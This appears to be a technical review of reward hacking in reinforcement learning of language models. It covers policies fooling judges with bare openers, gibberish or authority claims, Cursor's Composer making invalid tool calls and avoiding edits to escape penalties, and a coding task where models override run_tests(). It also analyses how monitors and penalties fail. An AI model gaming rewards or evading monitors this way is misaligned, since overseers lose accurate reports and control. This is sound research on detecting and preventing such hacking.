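The experiment had 36 main runs with seven judges. Twenty-four runs combined four judges, the two difficulty levels and the three versions of the policy. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three control runs started from a model with no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with 256 outputs per step (eight for each of 32 prompts). The judge's verdict was the only reward, with no KL penalty. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted outputs with that pattern was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

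Ten further runs tested predictions recorded in advance, four with one pattern blocked by a rule and six with only two planted patterns. One of the six shows how the calculation works. The judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The first pattern credits "my advanced algorithms" and declares the answer correct. The policy wrote it in 2.13% of its outputs, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The second pattern asserts that certain theorems prove the answer. The policy wrote it only 0.59% of the time, but the judge accepted it on 90% of problems. Their exposures were

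256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

The policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" first, at step 60, although a test of the judge alone would point to the theorems as the greater danger. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs in these six runs so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, the false-acceptance rate or the policy's frequency, about which pattern would be exploited first. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. The false-acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in four runs, and the policy's frequency alone in two.

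In the main runs, policies exploited a judge 12 times. The table shows how well each measure predicted this. The last column covers only the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measure taken before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on a fixed set | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

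AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen pattern that a policy exploited in some run has a higher score than a randomly chosen pattern that no policy exploited in its run, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and a coin flip gives 0.5.

Exposure looks only slightly better than the false-acceptance rate by this measure, probably because most of the comparisons are easy. Many patterns were never a threat because the judge almost never accepted them. Picking the first exploit from the few plausible candidates is harder, and the false-acceptance rate was right only half the time on that task.

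Lyu and colleagues reversed the sign of the judge's accuracy, so that a less accurate judge counted as riskier. A value below 0.5 therefore means that exploitation was more common when the judge was more accurate. With only four judges, this is weak evidence that accuracy does harm, but it doesn't support choosing a judge by accuracy alone.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they counted as exploited, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. In the 33 runs with planted patterns, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Without planting, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every output containing the pattern. At that rate, 300 rewards would take about 10,000 steps unless the pattern became more frequent.

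The formula predicts only the first exploit. Once one exploit fills most of a GRPO group, another can gain only if the judge accepts it more often than the first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern later overtook the first, although the second pattern's exposure before training was below 1.5.

A filter lowers f for the patterns it catches. Suppose ten hacks appear equally often in a test set. One filter stops nine out of ten examples of each hack, and another stops nine of the hacks completely but misses the tenth. Both catch 90% of the test set. The first cuts each hack's exposure tenfold, provided the outputs it misses have nothing in common that the policy could learn, while the second leaves the tenth hack's exposure unchanged.

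The evidence comes from one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned models, and planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, compared with 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. Planting strings shows that frequency matters, but odd outputs may arise differently in ordinary training. A larger policy could also find hacks outside the 14 patterns.

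### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not take over.

GRPO's comparison within groups helps explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, an accepted output has the advantage

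A = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

In the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems, which gave each accepted output an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, which gave each an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. (These values use the sample standard deviation, which makes them about 6% smaller than in the formula given earlier.) An accepted hack therefore received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems, where few other outputs in its group earned a reward.

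The policy also learns from the hacks that the judge rejects. A pattern's average advantage is therefore proportional to f − q, where f is how often the judge accepts the pattern and q is how often it accepts the policy's typical output. Training makes a pattern more common only if f is greater than q. The judge accepts the "advanced algorithms" string 61% of the time, which is far above the average on hard problems. On easy problems with q = 0.64, it would be slightly below average, and training would make the string rarer. When Lyu and colleagues added the comparison of f with q to exposure, the AUROC rose to 0.993. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole contrast.

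### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, policies found hacks that nobody had planted. The researchers first tested three rule-based verifiers for mathematics. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, so the false-rejection rate is one minus the recall. Precision was about 99% or higher. Average recall ranged from 86% to 93%, and the weakest verifier's recall fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems. On general science questions, recall was only 35% to 58%.

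To recover some of the wrongly rejected answers, they added a language model that rechecked whatever the rules rejected. They tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B both as it was and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 grading examples. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised precision from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each verifier. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions, but its grades did not enter the reward. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward jumped at about step 450 while the policy's score from GPT-4o fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. This collapse did not occur with the original verifier, which was less accurate.

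The results on mathematics benchmarks followed the same order. The best checkpoint averaged 55.0 with rules alone, 57.3 with the original model as the second check and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one. In a separate run on general science questions, the best checkpoint with the fine-tuned verifier scored 35.9% on a graduate-level test, slightly below the policy's 36.4% before training.

The fixed set contained answers from a capable model, which would rarely write just "{". Huang and colleagues therefore built a second set from 13 kinds of hack. Fine-tuning had raised the verifier's acceptance of empty symbols from 24% to 30%, and of claims to authority from 22% to 35%. It had lowered the acceptance of gibberish from 21% to 11%, but the policy still exploited gibberish. Before fine-tuning, the verifier accepted empty symbols and gibberish more than a fifth of the time, but the policy never exploited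 that version, so testing on known hacks also only partly predicted exploitation in training.

Exposure helps explain the difference. Lyu and colleagues used the same two verifiers with the same starting policies. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one.

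The scale of training may explain why the policy found these hacks without anyone planting them. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 outputs per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues, so a pattern with the same frequency and false-acceptance rate would be wrongly accepted 32 times as often per step. By step 450, the policy had produced about 3.7 million outputs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different policies.

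A verifier can be both accurate and robust. The specialized verifier xVerify-3B-Ia was more accurate than the fine-tuned model and almost never accepted the known hacks. It gives its verdict directly, without first writing out reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. Wong and colleagues found that judges with similar scores on a fixed benchmark performed differently in training.

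### An attack that missed the easiest hack

Testing a grader with hostile inputs is more demanding than measuring its accuracy on ordinary answers, but the test still covers only the attacks its designer allows. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution.

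They first attacked the Qwen model with an optimizer that used the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the score. The optimizer searched for strings of up to 100 tokens to insert between a problem and a flawed solution. Across eight flawed solutions, the attack backfired, lowering the average reward from 0.658 to 0.437. The same method raised the rewards from another model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, from 0.237 to 0.954, so the Qwen model looked much safer on this test.

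They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against it with GRPO, on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy was responding to every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is almost the same opener that fooled the judges Zhao and colleagues tested.

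Access to gradients made the attacker powerful, but the attack had to leave the flawed solution in place, and the solution's worst step still determined the reward. The policy had more freedom over what to write. It could omit the solution and write a sentence with no mathematics, which contains no wrong step. The experiment was small, and such a weak policy could solve very few AIME problems to begin with, so it had few correct solutions to lose.

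The Skywork models had a different weakness. In a fixed test, rephrasing a solution lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score by only 0.02 on average. But when Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against the 1.5-billion-parameter version and then rephrased the policy's outputs, the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, a loss of 43% of the policy's gain from training. The policy had apparently found wording that this reward model favored and that ordinary rephrasings had not exposed, although the difference in model size may explain part of the larger drop.

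### Better policies make subtler mistakes

A judge's error rate can also rise without any hacking, because the policy improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models grade one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the graders did worse on wrong solutions from stronger models. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger models' wrong solutions did not come from a separate, harder set.

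Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves a grader with little to notice. Filters that look for clumsy or incoherent text would presumably catch fewer wrong answers as the policy's writing improved.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models instead of following one policy through training. Also, a judge with a reference answer can check the final answer against it and ignore a persuasive argument. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat it as a hypothesis that reference-based verifiers deteriorate in this way during training.

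### Testing on the policy's own outputs

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The first measurement shows which errors the policy can already reach, and the second shows what it has learned to produce. For a filter, measuring both kinds of error means grading samples of the outputs it passes and the outputs it rejects. They also ask researchers to test model-based verifiers with hostile inputs and to report the final checkpoint as well as the best one.

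Their protocol also calls for researchers to record a trusted score alongside the training reward but keep it out of the reward, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The policy then gains nothing by fooling the trusted grader, but it may still do so by accident if the grader and the judge share a weakness. GPT-4o was among the judges that wrongly accepted bare openers in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had found close agreement between GPT-4o and two human graders on 1,000 answers, but that was another fixed test. In their training run, GPT-4o's score did fall when the hacking began, so it worked as a check there.

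*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by using a task with an exact score. To explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, their model cites the features that mattered. A program can work out the right features for each of the 124,416 possible requests. They trained the model, which has 4 billion parameters, against several flawed checkers and graded every output with the exact score, which did not affect the reward.

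One checker checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the policy's average score from this checker was 0.940, while its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late example, the policy cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average.

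Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each checker pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it scored the worse one higher. The checker that ignored irrelevant features made this mistake 21% of the time. Another checker, which lacked one of the access rules, gave scores that were far too low but usually ranked explanations correctly, and training against it did no measurable harm. For GRPO, a checker's ranking of outputs matters more than the level of its scores.

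They also recorded whether each checker scored too high or too low on average. Generous checkers that ranked outputs badly led the policy to pad its explanations, while harsh ones mostly weakened the learning signal. These measurements, combined with a short pilot run to see how often all the outputs in a group got the same score, predicted which kind of failure each checker would cause.

The fixed-test results did not predict how severe the failure would be in training. The checker that ignored irrelevant features lowered the policy's exact score by 0.218 points in the first implementation and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the second. All the models had about 4 billion parameters, and nearly all the useful evidence came from one family of tasks. The test also detected the weakness to padding only because its designers had included padded explanations among the pairs.

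## What should happen to a rejected output: a penalty, or removal from the data?

Dropping a rejected output seems more cautious than penalizing it because the filter may be wrong, but it also means that GRPO doesn't make a bad output less likely, as it would if the system graded it.

### Dropping gives an output the group's average

Take a group of eight outputs to one prompt. Two are correct and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433 (using the population formula), so each correct output has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Now suppose the filter rejects one of the wrong outputs. The advantages depend on what the system does with it:

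| Treatment of the rejected output | Correct outputs (2) | Wrong outputs that pass (5) | Rejected output (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward, like any wrong answer | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Dropped, but still counted as 0 in the average | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Dropped and left out of the average | +1.58 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Penalty of −1 | +1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |

An output has an advantage of zero when its reward equals the group's mean, which is 0.25 here. Dropping an output therefore has the same effect on it as a reward of 0.25, whether it should have received 0 for a wrong answer or 1 for a correct one. This limits the damage when the filter rejects a correct output, but it also means that wrong outputs avoid the negative advantage they would otherwise have received.

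A policy can learn to exploit this protection. Suppose a partial output has only a 5% chance of ending in a correct answer. If the group's mean and standard deviation stay as they were, finishing has an expected advantage of (0.05 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.46, while triggering the filter has an advantage of 0. Training makes finishing less likely and moves some of its probability to the rejected continuation. If the chance of success were 60%, finishing would have an expected advantage of +0.81, and training would favor it. A policy that can distinguish these situations will tend to trigger the filter when it is likely to fail.

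If wrong answers earn zero reward, giving rejected outputs zero as well is enough to remove this incentive. With a 5% chance of success, finishing (−0.46) is then slightly better than triggering the filter (−0.58).

### What a penalty does to the rest of the group

A penalty of −1 makes rejection worse than an ordinary wrong answer, but it also changes the advantages of the other outputs. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the −1 increases, so the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers that pass the filter shrinks from 2.31 to 1.67. The penalty also lowers the mean reward, so wrong answers that pass are discouraged less, with an advantage of −0.21 instead of −0.58.

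When rejections are common, even wrong answers can get a positive advantage. If the filter rejects four of the six wrong outputs and each rejected output gets a reward of −1, the two wrong outputs that pass have an advantage of +0.30. The policy then learns to write wrong answers that pass the filter, as well as correct ones.

This problem is clearest on prompts that the policy cannot solve. Eight wrong answers with zero reward have no effect on the update. If one of them gets a penalty of −1, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven wrong answers get +0.38 each. A penalty of −0.01 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, gives a similar reason for leaving out this division, which is that it greatly magnifies small differences in behavior when every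 output in a group is equally correct. Without the division, the −0.01 penalty would give the rejected output an advantage of about −0.009 and the others about +0.001.

### Broken tool calls at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that dropping outputs created a bad incentive in Cursor's training. The company trains its Composer model partly on live use. It collects user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

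Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files and run terminal commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the discarded examples never led to a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid tool calls as negative examples.

The 5% example predicts this behavior. However, the description comes from the company itself and doesn't include rates of broken calls before and after the fix, or for easy and hard tasks. Live use also rarely produces eight answers to the same prompt, so the training presumably compared rewards with a baseline other than a group average. Any baseline close to the average reward would create the same incentive.

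Jackson and colleagues describe a subtler case without a filter. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward function. A blanket penalty on questions would have been a poor fix, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request.

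### What training optimizes when rejected outputs disappear

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out what objective training optimizes when rejected outputs are dropped from the data. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the *critic*, predicts the expected reward. This prediction replaces the group average used in GRPO. They studied outputs cut off by a length limit, but the algebra applies to any filter.

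For one prompt, let P be the probability that an output passes, and m the average reward of the outputs that pass. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters increases a quantity fastest. By definition,

m = Σ π(y) r(y) / P

where the sum runs over passing outputs only. Differentiating this fraction gives

∇m = E[ (r(y) − m) ∇log π(y) | y passes ]

The right-hand side is the average update when the system drops rejected outputs from both the policy's update and the baseline, assuming the critic predicts m accurately. Training therefore raises the average reward of outputs that pass, regardless of how often they pass. A policy whose outputs pass 90% of the time and are right in 40% of those cases solves 36% of problems. One whose outputs pass 10% of the time and are right in 80% of those cases solves only 8%, yet it scores higher on this objective.

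The result changes if rejected outputs stay in the baseline. Suppose they count as zero there, so the baseline is Pm, but the system still drops them from the policy's update. The average update becomes

P ∇m + (1 − P) m ∇P

The new second term pushes the policy toward passing. If rejected outputs count as zero everywhere, including in the update, the policy follows the gradient of its overall average reward, Pm:

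P ∇m + m ∇P

Counting rejected outputs fully pushes the model toward passing the filter with strength m. Keeping them only in the baseline multiplies this strength by the share of outputs that the filter rejects, and dropping them reduces it to zero. Keeping them in the baseline therefore gives 40% of the full push when the filter rejects 40% of outputs, but only 2% when it rejects 2%, which does little to stop a new kind of rejected output until it becomes common. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the whole update for a prompt but does not change the balance between the two terms.

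In the group of eight, the advantages of the seven passing outputs add up to zero if the average leaves out the rejected output. If the average includes it as a zero, they add up to +0.58, which slightly reinforces the passing outputs overall.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three treatments while training the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems, with 512 outputs per step and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they dropped cut-off outputs from both networks' updates, the average reward of finished outputs rose, but the share of cut-off outputs approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Dropping them only from the policy's update gave the most stable training and the highest overall reward, although cut-off outputs surged once, near step 160. Keeping them in both updates made the reward collapse repeatedly. Full counting therefore has the right objective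 but does not guarantee stable training.

### What studies of the length limit found

The length limit is the best-studied filter of this kind. Training systems stop an output at a maximum number of tokens and normally count it as wrong if it has no final answer. Researchers call these outputs *truncated*, and they call dropping them *masking* or *overlong filtering*. The limit stops endless repetition, but it also causes false rejections by cutting off sound solutions that needed more tokens.

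Four studies from 2025 compared masking with penalizing on mathematics problems and reached different conclusions. In the table, 8K means roughly 8,000 tokens.

| Study | Starting model | Limit in training | Effect of masking, compared with penalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16K to 20K | Accuracy on AIME 2024 rises from 30% to 36% |
| He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8K | No gain in accuracy when tested at 32K |
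| Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on worked solutions | 8K, 16K, 24K, then 32K | Clear gain at 8K, smaller at 16K, none at 24K, slight loss at 32K |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* | Qwen3-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 8K, 16K or 20K | Clear gain at 8K, little at 20K |

*DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual argument for masking. A penalty can lower the reward for sound reasoning merely because it is long, which gives the policy a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. The six-point gain came from adding masking to a plain GRPO run.

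The final DAPO system returned to a penalty but made it gradual. Outputs of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and over the next 4,096 tokens the deduction rises steadily from 0 to 1, so an output of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Since a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a correct answer just below the final limit still scores about 0. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their changes one after another, so these gains might differ in another order. Still, both results fit the idea that the abrupt penalty did harm and that some pressure on length was useful.

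In the Skywork experiments, about 40% of outputs were initially truncated at the 8K limit. When He and colleagues fully masked truncated outputs, leaving them out of both the update and the group average, the accuracy of finished outputs rose, but truncation also rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking". Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with PPO. When He and colleagues kept truncated outputs in the group average and masked only their own advantages, the results were between those of full masking and ordinary penalizing, as the formulas predict.

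With a penalty, by contrast, overall accuracy improved in the first 100 steps mainly because the policy finished more often, and the accuracy of the finished outputs dropped sharply before recovering slightly. He and colleagues nevertheless chose to penalize. Training under the 8K limit cut the average length of their math model's outputs from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy when they tested it at 32K. Later stages with higher limits improved its accuracy and lengthened its outputs again, so the early pressure to be brief did no lasting harm.

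### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the limit cuts off. At 8K, it cuts off many solutions that are long but sound. About 30% of outputs exceeded this limit at the start of the AceReason runs, and Liu, Yang and colleagues say masking helped because penalizing all of them would have added noise. At 20K, *Tricks or Traps?* found that truncated outputs were more often repetitive or failed to stop. A higher limit rejects fewer sound solutions, so penalizing does less harm and helps the policy learn when to stop.

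The loss from masking at 32K was small. The AceReason model scored 62.3% on AIME 2025 with masking and 63.5% with penalties. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, it scored 45.1% with masking and 48.0% with penalties. The paper estimates that chance variation in a similar AIME score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the AIME difference is weak evidence by itself. The penalized model also did slightly better on AIME and clearly better on the programming problems when it had up to 64K tokens at test time. Each stage started from a model trained with masking in the previous stage, so the result supports switching from masking to penalties late in training but doesn't compare two complete runs.

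Skywork saw no benefit at 8K while two other studies did, so the limit does not explain the difference. The starting models and the problems differed. AceReason used fairly easy problems at this stage. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 could answer most of them in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, so a smaller policy could plausibly learn to fit its solutions under the limit. "Masking" can also mean two different procedures, and only He and colleagues compared them. They valued shorter outputs at equal accuracy, whereas the other studies judged masking mainly by accuracy. No experiment has separated these explanations.

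Masking truncated outputs also affected length differently across studies. In *Tricks or Traps?*, masking shortened outputs with an 8K limit and lengthened them with a 20K limit. At 20K, it also reduced the share of truncated outputs that were stuck in repetition, which had been growing without masking. In Skywork, masking at 8K raised truncation or slowed its decline, depending on the version. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small-scale tests and decided against it for Composer 2, noting another team's finding that it made outputs grow too quickly. Composer can also summarize its own work and continue from the summary, so it seldom reaches the limit.

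### Masking only some truncated outputs

A system can also choose which truncated outputs to drop. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained coding models with a conditional mask. It sets an output's advantage to zero only if all of these conditions hold:

- The output reached the maximum length.
- It is correct or incomplete, rather than wrong.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, a simple check for repetition.
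- A random draw selects it, with a probability that the researchers set in advance.

Outputs that fail any condition keep their ordinary advantage, so a policy that falls into a simple loop still gets a negative update. All outputs stay in the group average. Because of the random draw, even a promising unfinished solution is only sometimes exempt from a penalty.

With complete masking, performance rose quickly and then declined. Masking a smaller share slowed progress but raised the peak, and the conditional mask was more stable than either complete masking or none. Higher masking rates made outputs lengthen faster and settle closer to the length limit. But masking only 30% of the eligible outputs increased length about as fast as complete masking did.

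These comparisons used small models, by default a 4-billion-parameter model with an 8K limit. In one comparison with a 4K limit, the full method scored 37.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, against 35.9% for DAPO. The full method also used a different way of choosing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, so the mask may account for only part of the difference.

Masking can also leave too little data. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which a widely recommended setting dropped every truncated output. Many of the policy's normal solutions reached the length limit, so the setting removed most of the batch. The few outputs left in each group often had the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. Verma fixed this by raising the limit so that long solutions could finish.

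Masking rejected outputs leaves fewer useful groups, meaning those with both correct and wrong answers. If a policy solves a problem 25% of the time, a group of eight outputs contains both about 90% of the time. If only two outputs survive the mask, regardless of correctness, the chance falls to 37.5%. A single survivor has nothing to be compared with. Keeping dropped outputs in the average as zeros avoids part of the problem, because even a single correct survivor then has a positive advantage. Verma gives no percentages for the run but recommends tracking how much of each batch every such setting removes, which would also reveal a policy that was learning to get its outputs rejected.

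*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains a model to carry out research with tools, treats rejected outputs differently depending on the cause. If an attempt fails only because it ran out of tokens or turns, the system drops it from the update but keeps its reward in the group average. If the model writes a tool call in invalid JSON, the system ends the attempt and counts it as a format violation. An earlier version returned the error message and let the model continue.

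Cursor's experience supports the stricter rule for tool calls. A model can write a broken call at almost any point, which makes it an easy way out of a failing attempt, and a valid call is rarely hard to write. Reaching a length limit takes thousands of tokens and can happen to a good solution. But the policy still has some control over whether it reaches the limit, as the growth of truncation in the Skywork and EasyPPO runs shows.

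### Resampling until an output passes

Resampling has the same objective as dropping rejected outputs from both the update and the average. Every output in the group has passed the filter, so the baseline is m, and training again follows ∇m. The policy gets no reward for passing more often. Resampling keeps the groups full, which avoids the problem in Verma's run, but it takes 1/P draws on average to get one passing output, or about 1.1 draws if 90% pass and 100 if 1% pass.

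A related method, Group Filtered Policy Optimization, samples a larger group of outputs than it needs and ranks them by a measure such as length or reward per token. As *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes it, the method keeps a fixed number of the best outputs, computes advantages among them, and gives the rest an advantage of zero. The filter can't empty a group, because it always keeps that fixed number. But a long, wrong output that the filter drops gets no negative update, while a short, wrong one that it keeps does.

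A policy trained with resampling may also depend on the filter after training. Experiments with game-playing agents are analogous because they often mask invalid actions, which gives the same distribution as redrawing until an action is valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) tested agents trained this way with the true masks and then with masks that the agents predicted themselves. In one environment, the average return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Agents that had also learned to classify actions as valid or invalid did much better with predicted masks, and in another environment their return fell only from 39.2 to 27.5. These agents choose from far fewer actions than a language model does, but a developer who resamples during training should still either keep the filter in the finished product or give the policy a separate reason to avoid the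 outputs the filter rejects.

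## How strong should the filter's signal be?

A penalty discourages hacking only if it is large and frequent enough that hacking yields less reward than honest work. But a filter also penalizes legitimate outputs, so if the penalty is too strong, the policy can gain more reward by passing the filter than by solving the task. Wong and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on this trade-off, but they tested monitors for reward hacking, not filters for odd strings.

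### A coding task with a loophole

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt includes the name of the function that will check the answer, run_tests(). If the model defines a function with that name in its output, its version replaces the real one, so the output can pass without solving the problem. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and valid code earns another 0.5. The prompt doesn't describe this loophole, and before training the model tried to use it in only 0.09% of outputs.

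An output is a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones. A run counts as hacked if hacks come to outnumber correct answers or if it *degenerates*, meaning that the share of correct answers falls below about 6%, half the original model's rate. Each setting had ten runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 400 GRPO steps with 256 outputs per step. The policy wrote its code without reasoning first. All ten runs without a monitor counted as hacked.

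Wong and colleagues then added a monitor, either a judge (Qwen3-235B) that scored each output from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking, or a probe trained on examples of deception and similar behavior from other tasks. In the basic setup, a flagged output lost 3 points, as much as a correct answer earns. The policies still hacked in most runs. With the judge, they ended up only slightly better at the real problems than before training, and with the probe, slightly worse.

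### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem with probability s. The monitor catches a share R of hacks and wrongly flags a share F of honest outputs. A flagged output loses 3w points, so w = 1 in the basic setup. If all outputs are valid code and every hack passes its own tests, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3wR

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3wF

Honest attempts therefore pay more when

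w (R − F) > 1 − s

In a case that Wong and colleagues work through, policies were solving about 35% of problems when hacking began to rise sharply. A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of hacks and 90% of honest outputs has R = 0.9 and F = 0.1. With this monitor, a hack receives 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt receives about 1.25.

The real monitors separated hacks from legitimate outputs less well. On a fixed test, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of legitimate outputs. Its R − F was 0.64, just short of the 0.65 the formula requires at w = 1. The probe caught 51% and wrongly flagged about 10%, so its R − F was 0.41. With the probe, hacks would have received a higher average reward than legitimate outputs even if the policy had never learned to evade the probe.

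GRPO compares outputs to the same prompt, so these averages can hide problems on which the penalty is too weak. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, s is zero and the condition becomes w(R − F) > 1, which no imperfect monitor can meet at w = 1. In December 2025, Wong and colleagues published results from a smaller version of the coding experiment, with three seeds per setting and 200 steps. One of those runs failed in this way: a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy left hacks with an average of 0.8 points, while an unflagged wrong answer got 0.5. A penalty of 4 points instead of 3 would have lowered the hacks' average to −0.1.

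Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty's weight more widely in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts. A passing output earned 1 point, and every output lost up to w points depending on a monitor's score, where w is the penalty's weight. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 82% to 91% of passing outputs. After 120 steps, the share was 81% with a weight of 0.5, 30% with a weight of 1, and 1% to 5% with weights of 2 and 10. Longer training eliminated cheating at a weight of 1 but not at 0.5. At weights below 1, an output that passes by cheating earns more than an honest failure even if it receives the full penalty.

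A large weight did not make up for a superficial monitor. When Jiang and colleagues used a classifier based on word frequencies at a weight of 10, cheating returned to 46% of passing outputs by step 240. A classifier that also used the structure of the code kept cheating to 1.2% over the same number of steps.

### Too little signal and too much

To compare different ways of applying a monitor, Wong and colleagues define *monitor reward dominance* as

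D = average of |r_monitor| / (|r_format| + |r_correct|)

over the first 20 steps of training. Here r_monitor is the penalty, r_format is the reward for valid code, and r_correct is the reward for passing the tests. Hacking has not yet emerged at this stage, so almost every penalty falls on an output that isn't a hack. D therefore mostly measures the weight of the monitor's false rejections.

For example, a policy that solves 20% of the problems and always writes valid code averages 1.1 points before penalties. If the monitor flags 5% of outputs, with a 3-point penalty for each, the average penalty is 0.15 points and D is about 0.14 (using batch averages). If it flags 40%, the average penalty is 1.2 points, which is more than the rest of the reward, and D is about 1.1.

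They varied the signal in three ways. They set the penalty to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct answer. They changed the monitor's threshold so that it flagged more or fewer outputs. Finally, they compared a fixed penalty for flagged outputs, a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and what they call *screening*, which means dropping flagged outputs from training.

The probe's thresholds show how large the drawbacks of a more sensitive monitor can be. Wong and colleagues set the thresholds on data from other tasks, then measured the results on a fixed set of coding outputs. The last column applies the formula above with s = 0.35.

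| Intended false-rejection rate | Actual rate on code | Hacks caught | Penalty weight w needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 5.3 |
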